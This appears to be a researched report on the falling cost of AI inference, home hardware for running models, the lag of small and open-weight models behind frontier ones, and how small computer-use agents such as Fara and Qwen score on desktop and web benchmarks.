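| Gundlach and colleagues, 5 times | $8 | What will the cheapest adequate model cost for the whole test, including all the tokens it uses? |
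| Zhu, 40% | $216 | How far will list prices per token fall across the market for a given ability? |

The first row assumes that the cheaper model needs no more tokens than today's, which is often wrong. The second row best fits somebody who wants a fixed task done as cheaply as possible. Two other estimates of this kind are roughly similar. Gundlach and colleagues cite annual falls by factors of 24.5 and 3.2 on two sets of mathematics problems, and Zhu cites an Epoch report by Emberson and Roodman which estimates that the cost of a task has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. At that rate, the $1,000 job would cost 46 cents.

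These numbers are not forecasts, and their uncertainty compounds quickly. After three years, the job could cost from $69 to about $720 using Zhu's interval, or from 65 cents to $68 using Gundlach and colleagues' interval for the science questions.

### Why an agent's bill can rise while tokens get cheaper

The cost of an agent's work depends on three quantities:

cost per completed task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ share of attempts that succeed

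*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compares models by the cost of each success, which is the price per attempt divided by the success rate, and uses the cost of a human expert as the baseline. Suppose a small model costs 2 cents per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time, while a larger one costs 6 cents and succeeds nine times in ten. A completed task then costs 8 cents with the small model and 6.7 cents with the larger one. The formula assumes that somebody notices each failure and that failures do no damage. When an agent pays the wrong supplier, the mistake costs more than the tokens for a second attempt. *Cost-of-Pass* also tested common ways of improving answers by using more computing power at inference, and found that the extra success was rarely worth the money.

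Reasoning adds tokens that the user may never see. *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets* (Laurent, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all bill these hidden tokens at the same rate as visible output. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* reports that open-weight models tend to use more reasoning tokens than closed models on similar tasks. An open-weight model at half the price per token costs more if it uses three times as many tokens for the same task.

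For long tasks, the biggest item is usually what the agent reads. At every turn the program sends the model the whole history of the task, including earlier screens and actions. If each turn adds *a* tokens, an agent that works for *n* turns reads this many in total:

tokens read = a × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

An agent that rereads all the earlier text at each turn, and adds 800 tokens per turn, reads about 1 million tokens over 50 turns. The cloud consultancy DoiT cites almost the same figure for a typical 50-turn coding session, which also writes 40,000 tokens. Reading makes up about 85% of the session's cost. Because the total read grows with the square of the number of turns, a 100-turn session would read about 4 million tokens. If token prices fell by 40% over a year in which a firm doubled the number of turns in its agents' tasks, its bill per task would more than double. Providers reduce this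 increase by charging less for text that the model has recently read, often about a tenth of the normal price.

Newer models can also need fewer tokens for the same result, a saving that a measure based only on token prices would miss. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) relays an example from Epoch. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at a high reasoning setting used 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of a set of advanced mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at a low setting got the same score with 5 million.

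Nobody has yet shown a reliable market-wide trend for the cost of a completed task. Zhu's estimates range from a fall to a steep rise, and all their intervals include zero change. The estimates are this uncertain mainly because Zhu had to apply token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to every earlier month. Zhu's revised paper withdraws the per-task result of the first version.

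### Efficiency, competition and subsidy

A provider can cut its price because the model has become cheaper to run, or because the provider accepts a smaller profit or a loss. Only the lower running cost helps someone who runs a model on their own computer.

Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate the two. Any company may host such a model, so rivals quickly undercut a provider that charges far above cost, and the price should mostly follow efficiency. They then divided the open-weight rate by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, and attributed the rest to algorithms, a broad category that includes distillation, better training data and mixture-of-experts designs. The results for the two benchmarks with enough data were:

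GPQA Diamond: 5.3 = 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.43 (hardware) × 1.15 (competition)

Mock AIME: 11.7 = 3.3 (algorithms) × 1.43 (hardware) × 2.5 (competition)

Algorithms account for a fall of about 3 times a year in both cases, and using a newer estimate of hardware progress barely changes that figure. The figure may be too high, because part of the fall in open-weight prices could also come from competition. The venture capital firm a16z argues that open models reduced profit margins by letting cheap hosts compete. The figure also describes only the most cost-effective models. Among all the open-weight models in the sample, the cost of the science test fell by only 1.2 times a year, and the interval around that estimate includes a rise.

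Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, dates the start of competition to May 2024, when prices began to fall faster. That month OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, against $30 for the original GPT-4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at 14 cents. Du finds that the price of cheap models halves every 1.1 years and that of mid-priced models every 1.55 years, with no clear trend for flagships, the most expensive models. The fitted curves explain at most 31% of the variation in prices. Du also sorts models by price and counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5. A flagship that becomes cheap therefore leaves the group, which by itself would make flagship prices look stable.

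Subsidies are harder to measure, because none of these studies had access to the providers' costs. Du cites the gap between the prices of OpenAI's o1, at $15, and the comparable DeepSeek-R1, at 55 cents, as evidence that OpenAI was charging far above cost. That follows only if DeepSeek was covering its own costs, which Du assumes but doesn't show. Zhu warns that posted prices may be far above or below cost. If some providers now sell at a loss, their prices could rise again without any change in the technology.

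### Chips for the data centre and for the home

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the performance per dollar of data-centre chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. By Epoch AI's estimate, it rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation took over. The calculation covers 24 chips and uses the peak speeds that their makers advertise.

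A person running one agent at home gains more from extra memory and bandwidth than from faster arithmetic. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 launched in October 2022 at $1,599, with 24 GB of memory and 1,008 GB per second of bandwidth. The RTX 5090 followed in January 2025 at $1,999, with 32 GB and 1,792 GB per second. At those launch prices, bandwidth per dollar improved by about 17% a year, while memory per dollar improved by 7% over the whole 27 months.

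Then memory became scarce, as data centres took a growing share of the supply. In the summer of 2026, NVIDIA raised the price of the 8 GB Jetson Orin Nano Super kit by 60%, to $399. Its successor will be about twice as fast, but if it also costs $399, it will offer only 25% more speed per dollar than the current board did before the increase. NVIDIA has also released a 64 GB version of its DGX Spark desktop to limit the effect of higher memory prices. The largest model that fits on it has about 96 billion parameters, by the rule of thumb used for the table of devices, which is half as many as on a 128 GB machine.

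Across whole devices, the prices given earlier work out at very different amounts per gigabyte:

| Device | Price | Price per GB of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Compact desktop, 128 GB | $3,650 | $29 |
| Jetson AGX Thor kit, 128 GB | $5,499 | $43 |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super kit, 8 GB | $399 | $50 |
| RTX 5090 card, 32 GB | $2,500 (2025) | $78 |
| Asus ProArt P14 laptop, 24 GB | $2,599 | $108 |

The card costs more per gigabyte than the desktop or the boards because its memory is much faster.

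Scarce memory also keeps home users from getting some of the savings that providers get. DeepSeek's large mixture-of-experts model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and Du calculates that this cuts the computation per token by a factor of 18. A provider's customers, who may number in the thousands, can share the memory that holds the other 634 billion. A home user would need about 335 GB to hold the same model at 4 bits per parameter, more than any device in the table has.

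### What it costs to run a model at home

The cost of running a model at home is mostly hardware and electricity, and the cost per token depends on how much the owner uses the machine. As a rough calculation, assume that an RTX 5090 costs $2,500 and lasts three years, that it runs a 27-billion-parameter model at 100 tokens per second, and that the computer draws 600 watts at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the card runs constantly, a million tokens cost 26 cents for the card and 25 cents for the electricity. If it runs for one hour a day, the card's cost per million tokens rises to $6.34.

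By mid-2024, providers were charging 26 cents per million tokens for Google's Gemma 2 27B, according to Epoch AI's data. Providers also pay for hardware and power, but they serve many users with each pass through the weights. Most people therefore won't save money by running a model this size at home. They may still want to work offline, keep their data private or avoid a provider's restrictions. Once they own the card, each million tokens costs them only the 25 cents of electricity.

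Smaller models on efficient chips use far less power. SiMa.ai reports that a 9-billion-parameter model generates 42 tokens per second at about 7.5 watts, which is 0.18 joules per token. At that rate, a 30-step task using 300 tokens per step would take about 1,600 joules, or 0.45 watt-hours. The same number of tokens would take 15 watt-hours on the gaming computer with its larger model, about as much as a phone battery holds. Neither figure includes the energy for reading screenshots or running a robot's motors.

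The cost of electricity also limits how long prices can keep falling at the fastest published rates. On SiMa.ai's chip, a million tokens use a little under one cent of electricity. If Phi 4's price of 12 cents per million tokens fell by a factor of 50 each year for three more years, it would reach about one ten-thousandth of a cent. Energy use per token would have to fall by a factor of several thousand to make that possible.

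Better models reduce the energy needed for a given result. Gundlach and colleagues cite tests of local AI that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025 with the hardware held constant, or about 1.8-fold a year. That is close to the 1.7-fold yearly fall in provider prices for the lowest range of science scores, and well below the headline rates. Better models also account for most of the recent improvement for home users, who can download them for free but now have to pay more for a machine with more memory.

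## How far behind the best models are those that run on a personal computer?

Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, run in data centres, and their developers usually keep the weights private. The lag is the time between a frontier model first having an ability and somebody publishing a model that has the same ability and fits on a personal computer.

Epoch AI estimates that the best models that could run on a single gaming graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier in 2025. Most other published estimates of the lag cover open-weight models of any size, many of which are far too large for a home computer.

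### Models that fit on one gaming card

Epoch first calculated the largest model that each card could hold at 4 bits per parameter, after setting aside about 2 GB for other software and almost 7 GB for the intermediate results of a text of 8,000 tokens. The limit was about 28 billion parameters on an RTX 4090 and 40 billion on an RTX 5090. Epoch then plotted scores against release dates for the best models within those limits and for the best models of any kind, and fitted a straight line to each group. The lag is the average distance between the two lines, in months.

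| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | combined score on several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | which answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the Korean company LG, is one example of this pattern. It scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

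The first three rows are not independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes the other two benchmarks. LM Arena, where people ask their own questions and vote on the answers, gives a much longer lag. That fits Epoch's warning that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. But small models were catching up on LM Arena, where their best score rose by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for the frontier.

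An agent also needs more memory for its history than Epoch assumed. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens in one answer, and Epoch estimates that the intermediate results would take up about 15 GB. By the same formula, the largest model for an RTX 5090 would have about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. Developers can shrink this store of results. Users can also run larger models if they accept heavier quantisation or slower output, which Epoch expects would shorten the lag modestly.

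Epoch's comparison ends in August 2025, but its later data allow a rough update. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Alibaba released in February 2026, scores 144.9 in Epoch AI's 2026 table. It is the hosted version of a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, which take up 17.5 GB at 4 bits and fit on an RTX 5090. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the lag was at least ten months. This estimate is very uncertain. Epoch's interval for the Qwen model runs from 141 to 151, and a score of 151 would mean a lag of about three months, while 141 would mean more than a year. Other models of that size may also be better, such as Google's Gemma 4 31B, which the table lists without a score.

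Models that run on laptops have improved quickly too. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the top score on the Artificial Analysis index among models that can run on a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months. It describes this as a doubling every 10.7 months, but twice the score does not mean twice the ability. In the paper's list of models, a 4-bit version of Gemma 4 26B takes up 14 GB and scores 31, while GLM-4.6, a much larger Chinese model stored mostly at 2 bits, takes up about 110 GB, almost eight times as much, and scores 33.

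### Open-weight models of any size

Since January 2026, the most capable open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI. The average gap was 8 points on the capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These models are far larger than the ones above. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters and would need 500 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. It scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. On the same index, the Qwen model for a gaming card was at least ten months behind, so having to fit on one card seems to have added roughly five months to the lag.

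The four-month estimate may also be too short, because it depends on which benchmarks the index includes. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Nine are public, so developers can train on the questions, by accident or on purpose, and eight are private. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

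The study divides each benchmark into thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The study assigns that lag to January 2025, when the open model came out. Assigning lags to the closed model's date would distort the latest figures, because those figures would omit thresholds that no open model has crossed yet.

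This way of counting can make an open model look further behind than it is, because it measures only how long an open model took to cross a threshold after a closed model did. Kimi K2.5 crossed one threshold about ten months after a closed model had, which the study counts as a ten-month lag. But on the benchmark as a whole, Kimi may have been at least as good as the best closed models from partway through those ten months.

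Several other problems affect the result:

- Few benchmarks have tested every important model. The study drops a threshold if a missing model would probably have crossed it much earlier. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these decisions, and the human researchers overruled some of them, always to keep more data.
- The first model to cross a threshold is often one that got lucky on the test. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to be lucky.
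- To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through other companies' servers, where faults in the software can lower the scores.
- OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could raise its own models' scores.
- Only six of the 17 benchmarks have scores from a single independent tester who ran every model in the same way.

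The second, third and fourth problems all make open models look further behind, mostly on the private benchmarks, so 8 to 10 months could be too long. The public figure is probably too short, because models can learn public questions in training. The study includes a guess that the lag on real work is longer still, because large closed developers have more business customers and get more feedback from them. That is plausible, but the benchmark data cannot show it.

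Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is growing. *How far behind are open models?* found that it was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used other organisations' data and found that the lag had shrunk over two years to between four and eight months.

AISI has also run its own tests of cyber abilities, such as breaking into simulated networks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time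 to prepare for new kinds of attack.

A lag of months can mean a large difference in ability when the best models are improving quickly. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models and could not complete the hardest stages of an attack.

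None of these cyber results is about a small model. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (Li, 2026, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*) and would take up 800 GB at 4 bits. The lag on cyber tasks is therefore probably longer than 4 to 7 months for an attacker with one gaming card.

### Capability density

The models for home computers keep improving although the computers' memory has hardly grown, so each parameter must be doing more. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, proposed a way to measure this:

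capability density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. Its density is that number divided by its actual parameter count, so a model with 4 billion parameters that performs as well as a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3.

To find the effective number of parameters, Xiao and colleagues trained reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters. Such small models answer most benchmark questions no better than chance, so their scores are little help in predicting how a larger version would do. The researchers therefore first used the small models to predict how a reference model's loss on the correct answers falls as it grows, then used stronger, publicly available models to relate that loss to benchmark scores. They can then work backwards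 from any model's score to its number of effective parameters.

They applied this to 29 open models and five benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density at each date followed an exponential trend:

ln(highest density) = A × t + B

With *t* in days, A was about 0.007, or a doubling every 99 days (3.3 months). A later version of the study covered 51 models released from February 2023 to April 2025 and found a doubling about every 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, developers can reach the same score a year later with about one-eleventh as many parameters.

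The example in the original paper is MiniCPM, a 2.4-billion-parameter model that matched or beat the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B four months after that model's release. Epoch's capabilities index provides more recent evidence from outside the study. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 in July 2025, and its 35-billion-parameter model scored 144.9 seven months later. That is a 6.7-fold reduction in parameters, compared with the 4-fold reduction expected under the densing law. This suggests that the trend did not stop in April 2025, though a single pair of models cannot confirm the law.

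Xiao and colleagues caution that the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. If developers increasingly train on questions like those in the benchmarks, density will rise faster than real ability. They also found that pruned and distilled models usually had a lower density than the models they came from, so a pruned model with half the parameters usually performs worse than a good new model of that size. This finding dates from December 2024, a month before DeepSeek published the small models it distilled from R1.

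### Skills shrink, facts do not

The five benchmarks behind the densing law mostly test skills. Long division, for example, is a procedure that a model can apply to new numbers once it has learned it well. A better training method may fit the same skill into fewer parameters. But a model has to store facts such as the year a particular museum opened, because it can't work them out.

Li, who works at Pine AI, wrote 1,400 questions about facts of this kind. Some ask when an institution was founded or where a river ends. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one piece of their work. Li sorted the questions into seven levels of obscurity by testing models of increasing size. Fourth-level questions, for example, are those that a 235-billion-parameter model answered correctly and a 32-billion-parameter model did not.

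The share of correct answers depended very closely on model size. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, a model with 30 billion parameters would score about 24 points lower than one with a trillion.

Li then tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026:

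accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + β₂ × months

If factual knowledge followed the densing law, β₂ would be 1.29 percentage points a month, or about 15 a year. The measured value was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the data are consistent with no improvement. Even at the top of the interval, the number of parameters needed for a given score would fall by less than half each year, whereas under the densing law it would fall by a factor of 11.

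Developers' published scores on ordinary benchmarks show the same contrast. The table gives the yearly gain at constant size, calculated from Li's monthly figures.

| Benchmark | Mostly tests | Models | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | scientific reasoning | 30 | 24 points |
| MMLU-Pro | reasoning and knowledge | 25 | 10 points |
| MMLU | knowledge and reasoning | 30 | 7 points |
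| SimpleQA | recall of facts | 10 | 0.4 points |

Part of the gain on GPQA Diamond may come from tuning for the test, and the last row is based on only ten models. Still, the order is what one would expect if skills can be compressed into smaller models but factual knowledge can't.

*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), by Sturb and LawrenceC, found that the first version of Li's paper scored small models too generously and that about a tenth of its questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Li changed the scoring and removed 89 questions, and the results above come from the revised version.

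Two doubts remain about the flat trend. First, the scoring treats "I don't know" as a failure, and some newer models say it far more often. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer 85% of the questions at the fifth level, while its predecessor refused 15%. Sonnet is a closed model and was not part of the test over time, but if open models have also become more cautious, their knowledge may have grown without raising their scores. Second, a commenter on Sturb and LawrenceC's post argued that developers have little commercial reason to train models on very obscure facts. If so, the flat trend would partly reflect what developers choose to teach, and would not prove that a model of a given size can't hold more knowledge.

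### How much a small model can store

Experiments on memorisation suggest that there is also a physical limit to how much a language model can store. Li cites two estimates, about 2 bits per parameter from Allen-Zhu and Li and about 3.6 from Morris and colleagues. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking out the year a museum opened from about 500 possible years takes 9 bits, since nine such answers can distinguish 512 possibilities.

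At those rates, a model with 9 billion parameters can memorise between 2.3 and 4.1 GB of information, and one with 30 billion between 7.5 and 13.5 GB. That capacity has to cover everything the model memorises, including which museum each date belongs to. Li also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, the database that supports Wikipedia.

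Compression can lower the limit further, because a model cannot store more bits of information than its file contains. Whittle, the phone-sized model, uses about 1.7 bits per parameter. If the original model had stored the full 2 bits of information per parameter, compression would have had to remove some of that information. Benchmarks that mostly test skills could easily miss the loss.

The limit also applies to mixture-of-experts models. Li found that their total parameter count is a much better predictor of how many facts they can recall than the number of parameters active for each token.

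### Looking facts up

A small model does not have to remember a fact that it can look up. According to Li, Mallen and colleagues found in 2023 that models are unreliable at recalling less popular facts and that retrieval, which means finding a relevant text and giving it to the model, works where recall fails. Retrieval also works offline if the text, such as an encyclopaedia or a software manual, is on the device's storage drive, which is far cheaper per gigabyte than the memory that holds the weights.

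Many agent tasks require little obscure knowledge. When paying an invoice, for example, the agent can read the supplier's name, the amount and the account number from the invoice itself. Memorized knowledge matters more when the agent has to notice something the screen doesn't show, such as a setting in an unusual accounting program that will cause the payment to fail, because the agent may not know there is anything to look up.

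Longer reasoning is a poor substitute for stored knowledge. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without a reasoning mode, and reasoning raised the share of correct answers by only 2.3 percentage points on average. It helped most with moderately obscure facts and made no difference to the most obscure ones, which suggests that it helps a model recall what it has stored.

Retrieval takes extra memory, because the model has to read whatever it finds. Under Epoch's assumptions for a gaming card, every 1,000 tokens take up about 0.8 GB, so a 5,000-token manual page would need about 4 GB, nearly as much as a 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Newer designs can reduce this. Neither Epoch nor Li measured how much of the gap between small and large models retrieval closes.

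An agent that decides when to search also has to recognise when it doesn't know something. When Google's smaller Gemma models failed on the obscure questions, they gave a wrong answer 89 to 97% of the time and otherwise replied that they didn't know. The smallest versions of GPT-5 gave wrong answers in only 3 to 4% of their failures, so developers can evidently train a small model to admit ignorance. If a model doesn't do this, the program around it can run a search before every answer, but the model then has more text to process.

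## What can small models do on computers today?

Small models can already do much of the routine work that people do in a web browser. On one popular test of desktop tasks, the best small model scores higher than a frontier model from earlier in 2026. But testers have found that small models finish hardly any long tasks in unfamiliar programs.

### From screenshot to click

Microsoft's Fara-7B is an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters that operates a web browser (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025, *Fara-7B*). At each step, the program running the model sends it the user's instruction, the page's address, the three latest screenshots and a record of its earlier notes and actions. The model writes a short note about what is on the page and what to do next, then outputs one action as a tool call, such as a left click at a certain point on the screen.

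Fara-7B can also type, press keys, scroll, open an address, search the web, go back a page or wait. It can store a fact, such as a price, for use on a later page, and it can end the task. Many web agents also read the accessibility tree, a hidden list of a page's buttons and fields. These lists are often incomplete, so Fara-7B works out where to click from the screenshot alone.

Recordings of people using computers are scarce and expensive, so Microsoft had larger models produce the training data. One system invented tasks for real websites. Two models then attempted them, one planning and the other operating the browser. Three automatic checks, which agreed with human judges 83% of the time, removed the attempts that seemed to have failed. Microsoft kept 145,603 recordings with about a million steps in total, which cost about $150,000 at its estimate of roughly $1 each. It then trained an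 Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to reproduce the notes and actions in these recordings.

The training recordings stop at what Microsoft calls critical points, such as a payment the user has not approved, so Fara-7B learned to hand control back to the user at those points.

Microsoft compared Fara-7B with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, which also received the accessibility tree:

| Test on live websites | Fara-7B | GPT-5 agent |
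|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 73.5% | 90.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| DeepShop | 26.2% | 49.1% |
| WebTailBench | 38.4% | 60.4% |

At market prices for tokens, a WebVoyager task cost 2.5 cents with Fara-7B and 31.6 cents with GPT-5. Dividing by the success rates gives 3.4 and 35 cents per completed task. On WebTailBench, which Microsoft designed to be harder, a completed task cost 18 cents with Fara-7B and 99 cents with GPT-5.

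Language models judged these success rates, and the rates they gave were too high. Browserbase, which hosted browsers for Microsoft's tests, had people check Fara-7B's WebVoyager results and found a success rate of 62%.

Fara-7B generates only about 67 tokens per action, which would take a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits a little over two seconds on the $399 board. The model would need more time to process the screenshots, which make up most of the 124,000 tokens Fara-7B takes in during an average WebVoyager task.

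In June 2026, Microsoft released three successors. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, trained them on recordings from an agent built on GPT-5.4 and ran all four on the same tests:

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara1.5-4B | 80.8% | 57.3% | 27.4% |
| Fara1.5-9B | 86.6% | 63.4% | 32.3% |
| Fara1.5-27B | 89.3% | 72.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.4 agent | 93.4% | 83.4% | 57.4% |

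The smallest model nearly matched the score that the GPT-5 agent had reached on Online-Mind2Web about seven months earlier. On WebTailBench, even the largest scored 17 points below its teacher. The new models can also continue past a critical point, with the user's permission, to finish a purchase or send an email.

### The highest published scores

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, has some of the highest scores of any model that fits on a gaming graphics card. Its developers tested it themselves and published the results next to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

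| Benchmark | Type of work | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | desktop programs | 84.3 | 72.7 |
| AndroidWorld | phone apps | 81.9 | 62.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | typed commands | 73.0 | 78.2 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | writing a whole software project | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| ClawEval-MM, average score | tool calls with images | 56.9 | 54.7 |

The table leaves out SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software bugs, where Alibaba reports 61.7 for its model and 53.4 for Opus. Alibaba corrected faulty tasks before testing its own models but used the published score for Opus, so the scores are not comparable.

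Opus 4.6 was also at least two versions old by August. Alibaba's own Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, is a harder comparison. Tabbit's *qwen official release notes and complete performance results* lists Alibaba's figures for it, which are 86.1 on OSWorld-Verified and 86.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The small model is less than 2 points behind on desktop tasks but almost 14 behind on typed commands.

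Scores from different developers may not be comparable, even on the same benchmark. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) notes that one 9-billion-parameter model was allowed 50 steps for each OSWorld-Verified task while another was allowed 100. The second could also type commands to the operating system. One command can replace a long series of clicks, for example when renaming 40 files.

### Longer tasks in unfamiliar programs

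Small models do much worse on three newer benchmarks, each run by the researchers who built it. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested two agents with 8 billion parameters whose reported scores on OSWorld were about 50%. *MyPCBench* (2026) has 184 tasks on a personal computer, some of which involve seven or more apps. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks on desktops, phones and the web.

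| Benchmark | Small model | Tasks completed | Frontier model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenComputer | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 5.7% | GPT-5.4 | 68.3% |
| OpenComputer | EvoCUA-8B | 10.9% | GPT-5.4 | 68.3% |
| MyPCBench | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 7.6% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% |
| OS-Omni | Qwen3.8-27B | 1.2% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.5% |

The result in the last row is the most surprising, because the same Qwen model scored 84.3 on OSWorld-Verified. Here it solved four of the 300 tasks (1.3%) and a 9-billion-parameter version solved none, while people solved 77.3%.

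OS-Omni is a harder test than OSWorld. People needed 68 steps for an average task, compared with 15 on OSWorld. An agent passes only if the files, messages and records are all correct at the end. Common errors included clicking the control next to the right one, losing information while switching between programs and leaving a file unsaved. In a simulated bank, one agent made the same transfer twice.

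Even so, the Qwen result may partly reflect a technical problem. Every model from another developer did best on Linux, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 62.5% of the tasks. On the same Linux tasks, Qwen3.8-27B solved none and the huge Qwen3.8-Max solved only 6.3%, although both score above 84 on OSWorld-Verified, which also tests desktop tasks. A mismatch between the Qwen models and the test software, such as a different way of writing screen coordinates, could explain the low scores. Until someone repeats the test, the 1.2% is weak evidence of what the model can do.

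The other two benchmarks also show large gaps, which training partly explains. Awadallah and colleagues built simulated versions of six kinds of application, including email, a calendar and a marketplace. Fara-7B, trained only on the open web, completed 18.8% of the tasks in them. Fara1.5-9B, trained on other tasks in the same applications, completed 71.8%, close to the GPT-5.4 agent's 79.4%.

The two Fara models differ in other ways too, but a more controlled experiment gave a similar result. Microsoft built copies of four real websites and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on recordings from them. The model completed 83.4% of the tasks on the live sites, while the same model trained on a small amount of data from other sites completed 73.4%. A small agent's score therefore depends heavily on whether its developer trained it on similar software.

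### How errors add up

The earlier example of a 30-step task follows from a general formula. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of finishing *n* steps is:

chance of finishing = pⁿ

| Success per step | 15 steps | 50 steps | 68 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 46% | 8% | 3% |
| 99% | 86% | 61% | 50% |
| 99.8% | 97% | 90% | 87% |

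If a single mistake is enough to fail a task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time fails about two in five tasks of 50 steps. To finish nine in ten, it can make only about one mistake every 500 steps.

By the same formula, task length alone can't explain the drop in Qwen's score. A score of 84.3% on tasks of 15 steps implies a success rate of about 98.9% per step. At that rate, the model should complete 46% of tasks with 68 steps, but Shen and colleagues measured 1.2%. Either the individual steps were much harder in the longer tasks or something went wrong in the test.

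Steps in real tasks are not independent, because an agent can sometimes repair an earlier error. An agent that errs on 5% of steps but notices and repairs four out of five errors does as well as one that errs on 1% and repairs none. The agent can repair an error only if the error shows on the screen and can be undone. Opening the wrong page meets both conditions, but a bank transfer may be impossible to undo, and an unsaved document can look exactly like a saved one.

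One error can also lead to more. When Microsoft's larger models produced the training recordings for Fara-7B, they often got stuck repeating an action that didn't work. Awadallah and colleagues removed up to 25% of the completed recordings in which the models shopped for several items because they contained such loops. Only 7.5% of the completed recordings for a single item had loops.

All three Fara1.5 models succeeded less often on longer runs. The drop reflects more than accumulated errors, because harder tasks also need more steps and agents that get stuck take extra ones.

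Average scores can hide how consistent a model is. Alibaba Cloud reports results on Claw-Eval both as an average and as "Pass^3", which normally means the share of tasks that a model passes in all three attempts. Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B averaged 58.8, 5.5 points below Qwen3.5-27B, but it scored 28.0 on Pass^3, against 46.2 for the Qwen model. Pass^3 matters more to a firm that wants to run the same job every night.

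### NVIDIA's case for narrow jobs

A developer can avoid many of these problems by giving small models only short, repetitive jobs. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that most of the calls an agent makes to a language model are already short and repetitive. For example, an agent processing thousands of invoices might ask a model to pull the due date out of each one and return it in a fixed format. This job uses very little of what a large general model can do, so a small model trained for it should be good enough.

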